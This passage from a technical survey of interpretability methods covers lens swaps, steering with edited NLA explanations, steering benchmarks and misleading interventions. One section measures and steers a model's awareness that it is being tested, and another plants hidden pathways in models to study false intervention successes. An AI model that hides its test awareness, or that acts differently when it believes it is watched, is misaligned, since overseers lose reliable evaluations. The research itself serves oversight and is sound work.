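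Swaps also fail more often for some kinds of concept than for others. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 swaps produced the intended answer, and 101 did at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which repeats these tests on models that run the same layers several times, reports no successes in 48 attempts with numbers. The model may calculate with numbers using different directions from the ones the lens assigns to number words.

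### Steering with edited explanations

An NLA doesn't assign a direction to each word, but its reconstructor can turn any text into a vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an explanation, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference $\Delta$ between the two vectors. They then steered the model by adding this difference at a chosen strength $\alpha$:

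$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

In one test, Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". It normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. With enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers reported a success rate of roughly 50%. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

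Adding "mouse" to the text might have just made that word more likely, a problem that a second test avoided. The system prompt rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations at one token and averaged the resulting vectors over five explanations. Steering with this average produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. The edit affected the choice by changing what the model represented about the reward. However, the setting was fragile, and the original behavior did not replicate on the public interface.

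Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested edits with opposite meanings. An NLA explained Qwen3-1.7B's activations at paragraph breaks in its solutions to math problems. Vitenko replaced the last paragraph of each explanation with a prediction that the model would either double-check its work or continue, then used the edit to steer the model once at that break. The table shows how often the model's next paragraph began by expressing doubt.

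| Added at the break | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a paragraph starting with "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit that predicts doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit that predicts continuing | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Each edit had the effect its meaning implied wherever there was room for change. This NLA had an FVE of only 0.30 on reasoning text, compared with 0.63 on web and chat text, so its edits could have specific effects even where reconstruction was poor. Steering throughout whole solutions was less symmetrical, because reversing an averaged "continue" direction added doubts, but an averaged direction built from the doubt edit did not.

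These experiments test the reconstructor more directly than the verbalizer. Adding "mouse" to a false explanation could also produce a vector that makes the model write about mice. Vitenko did not test whether generic handwritten text would work as well as text based on the verbalizer's explanation. One edited explanation was right that the model had found a contradiction, but it also quoted a sentence that was not in the solution. A successful edit is therefore evidence about the edited concept, but other claims in the same explanation can still be false.

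### Changing the model and watching the readout

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the reverse test to NLA-measured awareness, the share of responses they flagged because an explanation indicated that the model recognized a test. To change the model's state, they took the difference between its activations on a prompt saying it was being tested and its activations on a matched control prompt, then added or subtracted this difference at every layer.

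On all six evaluations tested, adding the vector increased NLA-measured awareness and subtracting it reduced awareness. This held even for exam questions on which the model never mentioned testing. On three alignment evaluations where awareness was high enough to reduce, subtracting more of the vector steadily lowered both NLA-measured awareness and the model's mentions of testing.

This evidence is partly circular. The steering also altered the activations that the NLA read, so the NLA may just have detected the added vector. That would show that it can detect a representation of testing when it is added, but not when it arises naturally.

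Rewriting the prompts avoids this problem. For 11 evaluations, the researchers had Claude make the user's messages more realistic. For example, it turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone trying to identify a compound made in the lab. Awareness, as measured by the NLA, fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several differences were within the noise.

A rewrite also changes the text's format, so an NLA might respond to exam-like formatting rather than to the model's suspicion that it is being tested. The researchers designed their grader to ignore descriptions of format alone, and its judgments matched their own on 97% of 186 explanations. They still recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, since a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

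Gurnee and colleagues tested the Jacobian lens in a similar way, by telling the model what to think about. When Sonnet 4.5 copied an unrelated sentence while concentrating on citrus fruits, "orange" was the lens's top word at several layers. When the prompt didn't refer to a target concept, the lens almost never showed it. Merely mentioning the concept made it appear on most trials in the category and arithmetic tasks, and telling the model to concentrate on it raised the rate only modestly. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant made it appear much less often than merely mentioning it did, so the lens's output depended on more than the presence of a word in the prompt.

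### Intervention benchmarks

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early benchmark that scored tools by how well researchers could use them to change a model's output. The researchers compared the logit lens, the tuned lens, SAEs and linear probes on four models, with steering vectors and ordinary prompts as baselines. They used each method to try to introduce one of ten topics, such as yoga or coffee, into answers to 210 open-ended prompts. An attempt succeeded if the topic appeared in the text, and a language model also rated the text's coherence.

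The two lenses generally had the highest success rates for a given size of edit. They succeeded about 50–60% of the time while keeping the text nearly as coherent as normal. SAEs needed larger edits, partly because their labels were sometimes wrong. For example, a latent labeled "references to coffee" represented beans and coffee beans. Asking the model to discuss the topic gave a better balance of success and coherence than any of the tools.

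Bhalla and colleagues note that AxBench, a steering benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, produced similar results. A later comparison changed the order of the baselines. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) reports results by Gurgurov and colleagues for making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. The scores combine use of the right language with relevance to the question, averaged over 32 languages:

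| Method | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 84.5 |
| Prompt in English | 67.7 |
| Prompt in the target language | 67.3 |
| Linear probe | 48.6 |
| Difference between average SAE latents | 42.3 |

The SAE method added the reconstruction error back after the edit, so lossy reconstruction doesn't easily explain its low score. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) takes the more favorable view that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. It cites Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), who concluded that SAEs are good for steering if researchers select the right latents. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) has AI agents find suitable latents, and gives separate scores for how selectively a latent activates and how well it steers.

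These benchmarks measure control, which can differ from informativeness. A prompt that asks for yoga steers the model well but conveys nothing about an activation. Requiring a topic word to appear in the output also favors lenses, because each lens direction corresponds to an output word. The tuned lens did well on this test, although its directions were much less effective than the Jacobian lens's at changing intermediate concepts. Steering success could therefore be a misleading way to rank tools for a reader who wants to know how the model reached "red".

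### When a successful intervention misleads

An intervention can produce the predicted answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. Suppose pushing the model's activations toward Jupiter activates neurons that are inactive on ordinary text and happen to raise the probability of "orange". The intervention would appear to succeed even if the model had never used that direction to find a planet's color. Makelov and colleagues constructed a case of this kind, and Wu and colleagues disputed how common such cases are.

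In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models so that they could tell which interventions relied on them. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt. Liu and Chen then used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that swapping it between two prompts also swaps their answers. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of the successful interventions depended mainly on the planted pathways when these pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. This happened because the training rewarded only the right answer.

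The control repeats the intervention while holding every later neuron in the analyzed layers within the range it shows on ordinary prompts with the same answer. If the new answer disappears, it depended on activity outside that range. The control separated false successes from real ones with an AUC of 0.82–1.00 when individual neurons left their normal range. When only the combination of neuron values was unusual, the AUC fell to 0.39–0.70 on the three larger models.

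In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions failed this check. But in the models with planted pathways, the check caught at most 2.6% of the false successes that kept every neuron in range, so passing it doesn't rule out a false success of this kind. One warning sign is that in Qwen2.5-7B, when Liu and Chen barred the search from the most obvious directions, about 30% of the search's successes on subject–verb agreement relied on out-of-range activity. Jacobian lens directions should be less prone to this problem because they aren't trained to make an intervention succeed, but the pathway experiments did not include them.

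Interventions can also create activations unlike any the model normally produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves this for a simple case in which natural activations lie within a fixed distance of a center. Suppose the center is the origin, the distance is 1, and two natural activations are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Copying the second coordinate of the second activation into the first gives (0.9, 0.9), which is about 1.27 from the center and so outside the natural range.

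Liu and Chen's results cast doubt on the precaution of flagging activations that lie far from natural ones. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than chance at telling false successes from real ones, because the false ones tended to lie closer to natural activations. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags activations by distance and labels a flagged intervention harmful if it also has a sizable effect. The distance measure it uses was inconsistent across models and tasks in Liu and Chen's results.

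Comparing interventions that disturb the model equally is more informative. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes two token positions where the activations had drifted by almost the same amount. Patching the first restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, but patching the second did not (−1.4%). General disruption can't explain this difference, though a hidden pathway at the first position still could. The random vectors in the NLA experiments also control for general disruption. Another option is to keep activations within their natural range. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) does this by moving them along a curved surface fitted to real activations instead of in a straight line.

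Tests on SAEs need an additional baseline, because editing a latent usually means replacing the activation with a reconstruction, which changes the output even without an edit. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore compares each edited reconstruction with an unedited one, so that the SAE's reconstruction error doesn't count as an effect of the latent.

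The opposite error occurs when later parts of the model compensate for an intervention, making an important direction look unimportant. If a researcher removes Mars at one layer, a later layer may recompute it from the words "fourth from the Sun", and the model will still answer "red". Researchers can control for this by also fixing the concept's coordinates at later layers. Gurnee and colleagues did this when they swapped the part of each concept's direction that lay outside the lens vectors. Holding the lens coordinates at their original values reduced the share of flipped answers from 28% to 6%, so most of the apparent effect had come from later layers writing the new concept back into the lens directions. The 6% figure is still an estimate because fixing values can itself trigger compensation elsewhere, as Liu and Chen warn.

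Finally, a direction can have a strong effect and still have the wrong label, like the coffee latent that represented beans. Steering along a labeled direction can also fail or have unintended consequences on particular examples, according to evidence cited in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026). One way to check the label is to use the same swap with several questions. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced France with China, the model changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent, which a direction for French food would be unlikely to do. For the planet prompt, researchers could replace Mars with Jupiter and ask about the number of moons as well as the color. If the "Mars" direction meant only "reddish object", the color might change, but the number of moons should stay the same.
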